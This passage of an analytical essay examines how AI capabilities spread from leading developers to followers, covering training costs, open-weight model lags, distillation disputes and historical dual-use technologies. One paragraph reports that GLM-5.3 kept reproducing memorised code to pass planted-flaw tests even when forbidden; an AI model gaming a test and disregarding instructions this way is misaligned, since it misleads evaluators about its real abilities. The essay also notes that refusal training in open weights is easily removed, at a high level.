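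The models in the laboratory trial date from mid-2025, and by early October 2026 nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with newer ones. Most of the later evidence comes from written tests. On a test of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge in biology, OpenAI found that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the best models on that test came within five points of the estimated level of human experts. But written questions can test tacit knowledge only in part, and the models in the laboratory trial had also done well on written tests.

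Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report* that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how much the models help. Zhang recommends that evaluators state in advance whom they are worried about, including that person's prior knowledge, money, time and organisation. Otherwise, a test on students with a free laboratory may be mistaken for evidence about a terrorist cell or a state.

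### The craft of training a large model

Training a frontier model takes tacit knowledge of its own. Meta's researchers published a logbook of what they had to do, besides following OpenAI's paper, to match GPT-3. They used 992 chips for about two months. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and engineers swapped out more than 100 machines. Several times the model's error shot up, and the researchers went back to an earlier saved version, made the weights change more slowly and tried again.

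Developers have since built much of that skill into software. In 2024 Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips had been interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Automatic systems handled all but three of the interruptions without substantial help from engineers. In February 2025 DeepSeek released some of the programs it uses to run large models efficiently, so later developers can now download software for work that Meta's engineers had to learn at night and on weekends.

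Other parts of the work still depend on people who can judge whether a gain in a small experiment will carry over to a large model, or whether an odd result is an error or a discovery. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had an interest in making a rival look desperate, and such offers may partly pay for secrets that are easy to write down. Still, companies wouldn't compete so hard for individuals if published papers and code were enough.

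Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, have begun to do some of this work. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy said that agents had helped him little in writing nanochat, his small training program, perhaps because it was too unlike the code they had learned from. In March 2026, after tuning nanochat by hand, he let an agent tune it for about two days. The agent found about twenty further changes that also worked in a larger version, and together they cut the training time by about 11 per cent.

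The agent could gain experience from hundreds of attempts because each one took only minutes. Nobody can practise like that on a training run that lasts months and costs tens of millions of dollars. Weapons designers had the same difficulty with nuclear tests, which were so expensive and rare that the designers had to rely on judgement where they had no results. Agents will therefore probably replace human skill first in training small models, and later, if at all, in the largest runs. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed recovery from basic errors in longer tasks among the weaknesses of leading systems, but agents have improved quickly since then.

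An AI agent's skill also spreads differently from a person's. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge as something people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store and copy. Tacit knowledge, on their definition, is hard to transfer because nobody has put it into words. An agent that is good at repairing a failed training run has that skill in its weights. No one can write the skill out as instructions, but anyone who has the weights can copy it perfectly. A follower who once had to hire experienced engineers, or spend years training them, could download an open-weight agent instead. Running many copies might also replace part of a large team, which would weaken the organisational barrier that Gilli and Gilli describe, though the follower would still have to pay for the chips.

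## How AI capabilities reach followers, and how long it takes

A follower's cost depends on the price of each computing operation and the number of operations the capability requires. Both have been falling for years. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy. In 2021 it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of how such falling costs change who can train which AI systems.

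### The access effect and the performance effect

Suppose a developer spends i dollars on compute. The function f_h turns the money into a number of operations, and f_a turns the operations into performance p, such as accuracy on a test. Together they give

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Better chips improve f_h, and better training methods improve f_a. On a graph of performance against spending, either improvement raises the whole curve. A given level of performance then costs less, so more people can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the *performance effect*. Because both effects come from the same shift, whatever makes training cheaper for followers normally also gives leaders more performance for their money.

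In one example, a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual each have a fixed budget. At first, none of them can train a model with a particular ability. As training becomes more efficient, the large developer is the first to train one, followed by the company and eventually the individual. By then, the large developer is training much better models.

To put numbers on this, assume that performance depends only on the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the training method uses them. A capability costs $100 million to train. The price-performance of chips doubles every two years, as it roughly did from 2006 to 2021, and methods become g times as efficient each year. The cost then falls by a factor of g√2 a year, and the number of years it takes to fall by a factor of R is

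t = ln R / (ln g + ½ ln 2).

Published estimates of g run from about 3 to about 60. With those two values and one in between, the formula gives:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Years until the cost is $1 million | Years until the cost is $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 16-fold | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 60-fold | 1.0 | 2.1 |

The formula also gives the lag between a rich developer and a poor one. If one always spends $100 million and the other always spends $1 million, the second stays 3.2 years behind at a threefold yearly gain. But leaders' budgets have grown. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. If the leader's spending kept growing at that pace and the follower's stayed the same, the lag would grow by eight or nine months every year. Leaders also keep some of their best methods secret, and a few design their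 own chips, so followers don't get every improvement in efficiency.

A leading developer stops pulling further ahead at a task once there is little room left to improve. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can no longer get noticeably ahead, and everyone else catches up. The same would happen with a dangerous ability if a certain level of it were enough to cause the harm.

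For some specialised programs, the price of compute is hardly a barrier even now. Pilz and colleagues point out that an early version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations, less than a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. That much compute costs about $240 at the price Karpathy paid for nanochat. Pilz and colleagues think similar tools might help someone design a biological weapon.

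### Threefold or sixtyfold

The estimates of g differ so much partly because researchers measure different kinds of performance. Ho and colleagues looked at how well published models predict the next word in standard texts. The 22,000-fold gain they found between 2012 and 2023 equals two and a half to three times a year. Image recognition improved at a similar rate, with the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halving every nine months. The language figure covers the first long stage of training but leaves out most of what developers do afterwards to make a model follow instructions, write programs or reason through a problem.

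The figure of 60 comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The team compared models that reached the same score on tests of practical ability at different dates, and estimated how much less compute the later ones used. This "catch-up" progress includes better training text, improvements to the later stages of training, and whatever the later developers learned from the earlier models.

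Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scores 142. GLM-4.7, which the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released ten months later, took an estimated 4.4 × 10²⁴ and scores 145. GLM-4.7 therefore achieved a slightly higher score with about 7.5 times less compute, equivalent to a reduction of about elevenfold a year.

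A different pair could give a very different rate. The margins of error of the two scores overlap, and Epoch has to infer the compute from incomplete information. Anthropic also wasn't trying to reach a score of 142 with as little compute as possible. A company at the frontier uses a lot of compute to find out what works, while a company that comes later can concentrate on getting the same result with less. Comparing the two therefore shows a larger gain than comparing two developers equally focused on saving compute.

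The catch-up rate is more relevant to the diffusion argument because it reflects the resources followers actually need. But a group trying to build something no company had built yet would gain much less than sixtyfold, because it could not copy a stronger model's answers. Both rates may also overstate the gains for a group with a tiny budget, since some innovations save little compute at small scale.

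### Routes from the frontier to followers

Pilz and colleagues first assume that people can use only models they train themselves, then drop that assumption. Capabilities can reach followers in at least six ways, and most of them save the follower much of the expense.

| Route | What the follower gets | What the follower still needs | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and published code | The method | Compute, data and skill | No |
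| Staff who change jobs | Skill and knowledge of unpublished results | Compute and data | Hardly, since people keep what they remember |
| Released weights | The finished ability | Chips to run the model | No, though the developer can keep its next model closed |
| Distillation | Part of the ability | A model of its own to train further | The provider can close accounts, but the follower keeps the answers |
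| Theft | Weights, code or designs | Chips, and skill if the thief took only designs | Courts can punish the thief, but copies may survive |
| Independent work | At most the knowledge that the thing is possible | Everything else | There is nothing to take back |

Pilz and colleagues think efficiency improvements now spread mainly through employees who change companies, because leading companies publish so little. Several people who built GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and they didn't have to rediscover how to train such a model. California, where many AI companies are based, doesn't enforce most contracts that forbid people to work for a competitor.

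Followers gain the most from released weights, because they don't need the experiments, data and staff behind the training run. The main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which users can often undo easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

Leaks can have the same effect as a release. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and about a week later somebody posted them for anyone to download. In the best-known theft case, an American jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and the software that connects them. Such files would help only an organisation rich enough to build a large computing centre.

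Only a few companies publish the weights of very capable models, and they may stop. If they did, most followers would depend on the price of training, and those with small budgets would be years behind instead of months. Meta released the weights of its Llama models but kept their successor, Muse Spark, closed. *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, an article in the Japanese technology magazine @IT about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, describes other signs of retreat. The Chinese company Moonshot attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to Kimi K2, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest model while giving away a small one. Developers also wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, more often for commercial reasons than for safety.

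Giving away a model that cost millions is hard to justify unless it helps sell something else. Nvidia earns money from the chips that run open models, and Alibaba hopes to draw customers to its cloud service. The Chinese government also supports open-weight developers, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion. A start-up with no such income has more reason to stop releasing its models as they become valuable. But one capable company that keeps releasing its models is enough to supply everyone else.

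### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is the most disputed of these routes, because outsiders can seldom tell how much it contributed to a model. After OpenAI accused it of distillation, DeepSeek wrote that it had not deliberately added answers from OpenAI's models in the last stage of training the model behind R1, but that the web pages it trained on contained many such answers. If so, anyone who trains a model on recent web pages does some distillation by accident.

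Anthropic made a larger accusation in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In July, less than a week after Moonshot presented Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its own accusations of illicit distillation and suggested sanctions or a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models. According to @IT, American developers base their complaints on their terms of service because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's weights. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

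Both the accusers and the accused have a great deal of money at stake. Skill is an ordinary explanation for at least part of the Chinese companies' success. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* attributes the strength of Zhipu's model mainly to the company being very good at its work. Zhipu dates from 2019, and researchers at Tsinghua University released the first GLM model in March 2021. Few groups have worked on such models for so long. A company needs that kind of experience to make much use of another model's answers, so skill and distillation are not really competing explanations.

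How much followers depend on distillation may become clearer from their progress than it has from the accusations. In October 2026 Anthropic described new defences against distillation, and developers now commonly hide their models' full reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy. If followers depend heavily on distillation, they should begin to fall behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released on 4 November, was closer to the frontier than Kimi K3 had been at its release. This is weak evidence against heavy dependence, because Moonshot could have collected any answers it used before the new defences existed.

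### Copies of GPT-3 and o1

GPT-3 spread slowly by later standards. *The replication and emulation of GPT-3* (Cottier, 2022) found that the cost of replicating the model had fallen considerably in two years, thanks to better chips, published information and free software. MosaicML, an American start-up, claimed in 2022 that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the original price. Yet only well-funded companies, and collaborations that included companies, universities and government bodies, had produced comparable models. EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers formed to replicate GPT-3, got no further than a model with 20 billion weights, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

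The lag depended on who was following. In Cottier's case studies for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, after seven months but didn't announce it for another year. Anyone who relied on public information in 2021 would therefore have overestimated OpenAI's lead. Meta, the first to share the weights of a model as good as GPT-3, took 23 months.

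Reasoning models spread faster. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts DeepSeek's R1 model 130 days behind the first closed model with the same score, which is exactly the time between OpenAI's release of a preview version of o1 and the release of R1. DeepSeek compared R1 with the improved o1 of December 2024, which had been out for only about six weeks.

DeepSeek reported that the reinforcement learning that produced R1 cost $294,000. But R1 started from another of the company's models, V3, which had cost $5.6 million to train, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. The total is just under $6 million, still a small sum for a leading model. Both figures cover only the compute for successful training runs and leave out failed experiments, salaries and data collection. DeepSeek also owned its chips, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated its total spending on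 servers at about $1.6 billion.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the organisation's findings, describes R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, another widely repeated figure. That is close to the ratio of the prices the two companies charged customers, and OpenAI's price may have included a large profit.

University groups then reported spending much less. In early 2025 researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained a model called s1 in 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is about seven chip-hours, worth roughly $20. The model beat o1-preview on some competition mathematics but remained well behind it on a test of graduate-level science. The researchers used 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning generated by a Google model, so s1 is a product of distillation. They also started from an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion weights. Alibaba had trained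 that model on about 18 trillion words and word fragments, which would have taken some 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than ten times what GPT-3 took. The additional training for s1 took less than a hundred-thousandth of the operations Alibaba had used.

A Berkeley group spent about $4,500 on DeepScaleR, a model with only 1.5 billion weights that also narrowly beat o1-preview on a mathematics contest. The group started from a small Alibaba model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. In both cases, the model had most of its ability before the university group began work. These projects show that adding a skill to a good open-weight model can cost very little, but not that anyone could build such a model from nothing for the same money.

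That still matters for dangerous uses, because somebody who wants a harmful skill can also start from a free model. Under premise 3, many people would eventually be able to afford a capability. In these cases, a few rich companies paid for it and then gave it away, which gives many people the same ability much sooner.

### How far open-weight models trail

Since 2025, several organisations have measured the lag of the best open-weight models. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at three months. For January to May 2026, it found an average of four months.

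For each day in the period, Epoch finds the open-weight model with the highest ECI score, then looks for the most recent date on which the best model overall was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of these samples. This threshold is generous to the followers, and the lag grew from four months to six when Epoch required the open-weight model's own score to be higher.

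A cross-check also supports the longer figure. The average difference between open and closed models in that period was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that speed, 8 points take about seven months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

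AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months at computer attacks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On a set of 70 short tasks ranging from beginner to expert level, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 from June 2026 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also used simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. One of them takes 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

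AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it had few of them. They also contain no active defenders. But the longer lag on the longer task is plausible, since a 32-step attack gives a model many more chances to fail than a short exercise does. An assessment of GLM-5.2 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is consistent with this. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cyber security at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

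AISI also warned that its result didn't show whether open-weight models would match the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, gave partial evidence on this. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that it can build complete cyber exploits by itself, an ability that their employer, Anthropic, had announced in Mythos Preview five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and argues for restrictions on dangerous models, so they have a reason to emphasise how quickly the ability spread. They don't claim that the two models are equally good.

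Independent tests suggest a somewhat longer lag. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports for Epoch AI that GLM-5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks. The model completed three at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

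The lag also varies by ability. Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind in September 2026 on a test in which models reason from photographs about assembling IKEA furniture.

It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI's figure fell between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch's general figure rose slightly. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows that a single index can mislead. In June, Dborin extended the trend on a popular index where the gap had been shrinking since 2024, and it reached zero on the date in the title. He then repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks and found that their average lag had stayed at just under five months the whole time.

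On 3 December, Raschka found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November. The lag grows by one day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so lags measured on the day of a release look shorter than averages over time.

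Some observers expect the gap to widen. Tom's Hardware reported in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, up from three to six. The United States had tightened its rules on data centres that rent out advanced chips in Asia, and Zhipu had reportedly postponed releases because it could not get enough chips. Raschka's December assessment doesn't yet support this forecast, but a chip shortage would affect the next generation of models more than those already trained.

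Even by the more cautious estimates, AI spreads between developers faster than most of the technologies in older studies. The patented products that Mansfield examined usually took rivals years to imitate. An open-weight model six months behind the frontier is a complete rival product, and it usually cost its developer a great deal to train. The lag has also shrunk considerably since GPT-3, although most of the decrease came before 2025.

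### From a data centre to a desk

People who download a large open-weight model still need somewhere to run it. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which at one byte each fill 14 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Karpathy paid about $3 per chip per hour for nanochat, and at that rate renting 14 chips costs about $42 an hour. A small company or a criminal gang can easily afford this. But the owner of the hardware might notice what they are doing and could cut them off, which the model's developer cannot do.

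Smaller models remove that last dependence. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Zhang cites this study for a lag of six months to a year between open-weight models in general and the frontier, but the study covers only models that fit on such a card, and the largest open-weight models arrive sooner. The longer lag applies to someone who wants to run a model at home, where no company can monitor its use.

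Models can differ more in running cost than in ability. In AISI's tests, one attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was clearly weaker on the networks, but someone with $85 could run it about 70 times. If an attack needs to succeed only once, a cheap model that sometimes succeeds may be as useful as an expensive one that usually does.

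### Why benchmarks may understate the lag

Epoch gives two reasons to think the real gap is larger than its estimate of four months. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers work harder at raising public scores. The leading closed laboratories also don't always release their best models. But the estimate could be too high, because people who test open-weight models often use outside companies to run them, and a badly configured service lowers the score. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

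A model can also do well on a test because it has seen the answers. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model remembered many of the original programs, so it could compare them with the altered versions. This recall contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular forbade it. A real attacker looking for an unknown flaw has no correct version to compare with, so a score obtained this way overstates the danger. Irregular also saw this behaviour in closed models, and it is unclear whether it inflates followers' scores more than leaders'.

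The choice of benchmark matters even when the answers haven't leaked. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that one fixed set of tests is a poor way to track the gap over the years, because an old test eventually becomes so easy that leaders and followers all get nearly full marks and the gap seems to vanish. They add that R1, despite its high scores, did hardly any economically valuable work, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. If they are right, the gap in usefulness was much wider in early 2025 than R1's 130-day lag suggests, and has since narrowed more than the benchmarks show.

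How far apart two models appear can depend on which index a reader sees. On the long-run Artificial Analysis index that Raschka used, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 in December and Kimi K3.1 Pro 337. Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 and 47 on another index from the same company. Artificial Analysis had recently changed this second index, and Chinese models did worse on some of the new parts, including one that tests how often a model invents facts. The two indexes use different units, so readers can't compare the gaps directly.

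Unreleased models are the hardest part of the gap to measure. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but let only selected defenders use it, and DeepMind kept Gopher to itself for a year. A study that counts from public release would ignore such models. An open-weight model could then seem to have reached the frontier when it had only matched the best publicly available models. Followers may also hold back finished models, which could make the gap look larger than it is, but leaders have more reason to do so when an ability is dangerous.

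## Historical cases of dual-use technologies that spread

A lag of a few months shows how soon followers get an AI capability, but not how much harm they will do with it. The best evidence about harm comes from older dual-use technologies that have already spread, or that people expected to spread. Nuclear weapons, dynamite, consumer drones, stolen hacking tools and laboratory-made viruses differ enough to be worth comparing. For each, it helps to know what the insight was, what else people needed, how long the technology took to spread widely, who did harm with it and what limited the harm.

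### Nuclear weapons

The Nth Country Experiment showed that by the mid-1960s, capable young physicists could design a crude atomic bomb from published papers. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that these states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. After the United States, another of the nine acquired nuclear weapons every seven or eight years on average until North Korea's first test in 2006, and no new state has acquired them since.

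Many people had expected nuclear weapons to spread much faster. In March 1963, when four states had them, President John F. Kennedy said he saw a possibility that 15, 20 or 25 would have them in the 1970s. By the end of that decade six or seven did, depending on whether one counts India, which had tested a device but probably had no arsenal.

The usual explanation for the limited spread of nuclear weapons is that fissile material is scarce, because the plants that make it are expensive and hard to hide. According to Bostrom, no non-state group is believed to have ever had a nuclear weapon. Police have seized small amounts of weapons-usable material from smugglers since the collapse of the Soviet Union, but no disclosed seizure has been large enough for a bomb. Outsiders can also use a country's supply of fissile material to estimate how many weapons it could have. The Korea Herald's *Deployed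 nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal* cites the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate that North Korea has 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more.

Scarcity explains the absence of terrorist bombs better than it explains the small number of nuclear states. Japan and Germany could have built a bomb decades ago. About thirty states have explored building one, and most gave up the idea. Sweden ended its programme around 1970, Taiwan and South Korea stopped under American pressure, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without the bomb promised not to acquire it and accepted inspections. Bostrom partly credits such treaties for the small number of nuclear states.

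Kennedy's warning may therefore have helped prevent what he feared, since the prospect of 25 nuclear states was a main reason for negotiating the treaty. His failed forecast is thus weak evidence that people generally exaggerate the spread of dangerous technologies. The controls also worked on governments, which had trade and alliances to lose, but worked less well on A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who took enrichment designs from a company in the Netherlands in the 1970s. His network later sold equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

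The deadliest use of nuclear weapons came when only the United States had them. Its bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of 1945. None of the eight other countries that now have nuclear weapons has used them in war.

### Dynamite

In 1867 the Swedish chemist Alfred Nobel patented dynamite, which made a powerful but unstable explosive reasonably safe to carry and sell. He had begun his experiments in a shed behind the family home. The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin has studied how dynamite spread from industry to political bombers. In *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020), she groups it with the radio and the aeroplane, which civilians also invented at home, each for less than $1,000.

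Within ten years, Nobel was part owner of 16 explosives factories in 14 countries, according to the Nobel Prize website's *Alfred Nobel's dynamite companies*. His plant at Krümmel in Germany made 11 metric tons of dynamite in 1867 and 3,150 in 1874, according to *Amount of Dynamite Produced in Krümmel*. On average, output doubled about every ten months, though it grew much faster at the start.

Nobel's patents on dynamite did not hold competitors back for long. Imitators sold as many as 125 varieties, according to *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of Cronin's book *Power to the People*. Governments hesitated to restrict dynamite because railways and mines depended on it. In Oregon, anybody could buy it for 36 cents a pound.

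In 1881, fourteen years after dynamite was patented, Russian revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II with a bomb. Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, describes a feedback loop in which spectacular bombings drew people to anarchism, and the new recruits carried out more bombings. Newspapers and the telegraph contributed by spreading the details around the world. Armies had paid little attention to dynamite because it was too unstable for artillery, so officials did not expect small groups to make weapons from it.

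Cronin collected reports of 1,291 bombings and found that the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a factory that made high explosives. She takes this as evidence that the attacks followed the spread of production. The finding fits her account but tests it only loosely, because a circle with a 150-mile radius covers more ground than England and Wales together, and manufacturers built near the same industrial regions that had most of the targets and many of the angry workers.

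The bombings caused great alarm but killed relatively few people. *Anarchist Terrorism and Global Diasporas, 1878–1914* reports more than 220 dead and over 750 injured in real or alleged anarchist attacks outside Russia, or about six deaths a year. The dead include people who were shot or stabbed. In the United States, anarchists and trade unionists carried out 216 bombings between 1867 and 1934, about three a year. The worst, on Wall Street in 1920, killed more than 30 people.

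Each attack used up its explosive and hurt only those nearby, so the harm grew roughly in proportion to the number of attackers. Regulation may also have helped. Hammes writes that it reduced bombings in Europe, while bombings in America continued until the country addressed the grievances behind them. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of regulation, because European governments also hunted anarchists more aggressively and passed social reforms in the same decades.

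### Which technologies violent groups adopt

Cronin builds a general theory on this history. In a *closed* technological revolution, states or scientific elites control access to new technologies, which are expensive, rare and difficult to build. She gives nuclear weapons and radar as examples. In an *open* one, anyone can buy the technology, alter it and find new uses for it.

She argues that violent groups rarely use the most advanced technology and instead use common technology in unexpected ways. They are drawn to technologies that are cheap, effective, and easy to get, use, carry and hide. It also helps if a weapon is useful in many situations, works well with other new technologies and makes a good symbol. Dynamite had nearly all of these qualities.

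A closed technology can become open when its holder decides to share it, as the Soviet Union did with the Kalashnikov rifle, or AK-47. The Soviet Union adopted the rifle in the late 1940s and at first kept it even from its North Korean allies, but under Nikita Khrushchev it began sharing the rifle to win friends and earn money. China, Egypt, Poland and others were soon making their own, and Yugoslavia copied it without permission. According to figures Cronin cites, rebels won 34.9 per cent of their wars against states between 1900 and 1949, and 55 per cent after 1950. She doesn't attribute the whole change to the rifle. The end of the colonial empires and the superpowers' habit of arming each other's enemies probably mattered more.

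Law's co-author Deborah Avant objects that almost every quality on Cronin's list also makes a technology good for ordinary purposes. A bicycle, for example, is cheap, simple, portable and useful in many situations. This overlap is a serious weakness if the list is meant to predict danger. The theory seems more useful for ruling technologies out, since a small group is unlikely to want a weapon that is expensive, hard to operate and impossible to hide, however destructive it is.

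Avant also asks why the book gives dynamite and the Kalashnikov so much space. Cronin replies that she wanted to explain why these two technologies had an outsized effect on political violence. She did examine some explosives that never caught on in the same way, such as guncotton and ballistite. But a theory derived mainly from two successes needs testing on technologies chosen for reasons other than their success.

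### Consumer drones

The spread of drones is a partial test of the argument that a technology becomes dangerous once a few insights are widely known. In 2010 the French company Parrot began selling a small four-rotor drone that people steered with a phone. The Chinese company DJI followed in 2013 with a model for under $700. These drones were possible because the smartphone industry had made sensors, batteries and processors small and cheap, not because of any single insight. Buyers did not have to understand any of these parts.

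In 2011 the FBI arrested a physics graduate in Massachusetts who planned to fly a model aircraft carrying explosives into the Pentagon. By 2016 the Islamic State (ISIS) was attacking soldiers in Iraq with modified hobby drones and drones it had built itself. Hammes reports that in 2017 the group flew 70 drone missions within 24 hours and nearly halted Iraqi military movement. The Iraqis could do little except shoot at the drones with rifles. Hamas and Hezbollah also used such drones.

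After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, both armies used drones on a far larger scale. They bought hobby drones by the thousand and then set up industries to make their own, and Ukraine was soon producing well over a million a year. United Nations monitors found that in January 2025 short-range drones killed and injured more civilians in Ukraine than any other weapon. This partly confirms the view in Cronin's book, published before the invasion, that cheap commercial technology would change warfare. However, she wrote mainly about terrorists and insurgents, and the heaviest users were two states.

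In countries at peace, drones have so far killed very few people, even though anyone can buy one. A hobby drone carries little and flies a short distance, and a terrorist can kill people more easily with a car or a gun. Armies get much more from the same machines because they also have factories, trained pilots and a steady supply of explosives.

Unlike Nobel, drone makers kept some control over their products after selling them. Jennifer Spindel, one of Law's coauthors, notes that DJI's drones sent their location back to the company, and that the US military stopped using them in 2017. DJI blocked flights over parts of Iraq and Syria that year, and in 2022 it stopped selling to both Russia and Ukraine. Users found ways around the flight blocks, and resellers kept supplying both armies with its drones.

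### Stolen hacking tools

Drones took six years to become weapons and about twelve to be used on a mass scale in war. Leaked software spread much faster. On 14 April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. One of them, EternalBlue, broke into Windows computers through a flaw that the agency had reportedly known about for more than five years.

Four weeks later, the WannaCry program used EternalBlue to spread by itself between computers. Within days it had locked the files on more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and demanded a ransom for each. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, which cancelled thousands of appointments. On the first day, a British security researcher accidentally found a way to stop most of the spread. Estimates of the damage range from a few hundred million dollars to $4 billion.

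NotPetya followed on 27 June, 74 days after the leak. It entered through Ukrainian accounting software and quickly reached multinational companies, including the shipping line Maersk. It was one of the most expensive computer attacks in history, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. Such totals are rough because they combine losses that companies reported with guesses about everyone else's, and some of the sales counted as lost were probably only delayed.

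Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw on 14 March, a month before the leak and 59 days before WannaCry. Most of WannaCry's victims had not installed it. Hospitals in particular ran old equipment that they could not easily update or switch off. The patch did not fully protect against NotPetya, which collected passwords from infected machines and used them to reach others.

After the leak, anyone could download the tools, and they worked as delivered. The worst damage came from attackers who already had skilled programmers, not from amateurs. The American and British governments attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russian military intelligence. The leak saved both attackers the work of finding the flaw, but they still had to build an attack around it. NotPetya's makers seem to have lost control of it, since it damaged companies in Russia.

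Unlike dynamite and rifles, most software exploits become less useful as people install patches. EternalBlue still worked on unpatched machines years later, but nobody could use it to repeat the 2017 attacks on the same scale.

### Laboratory-made viruses

Work in biology can depend on both published information and physical goods that someone has to supply. In 2002, researchers in New York State announced that they had made live poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and DNA ordered by mail. Since then, the price of made-to-order DNA has fallen from several dollars per letter of genetic code to less than ten cents.

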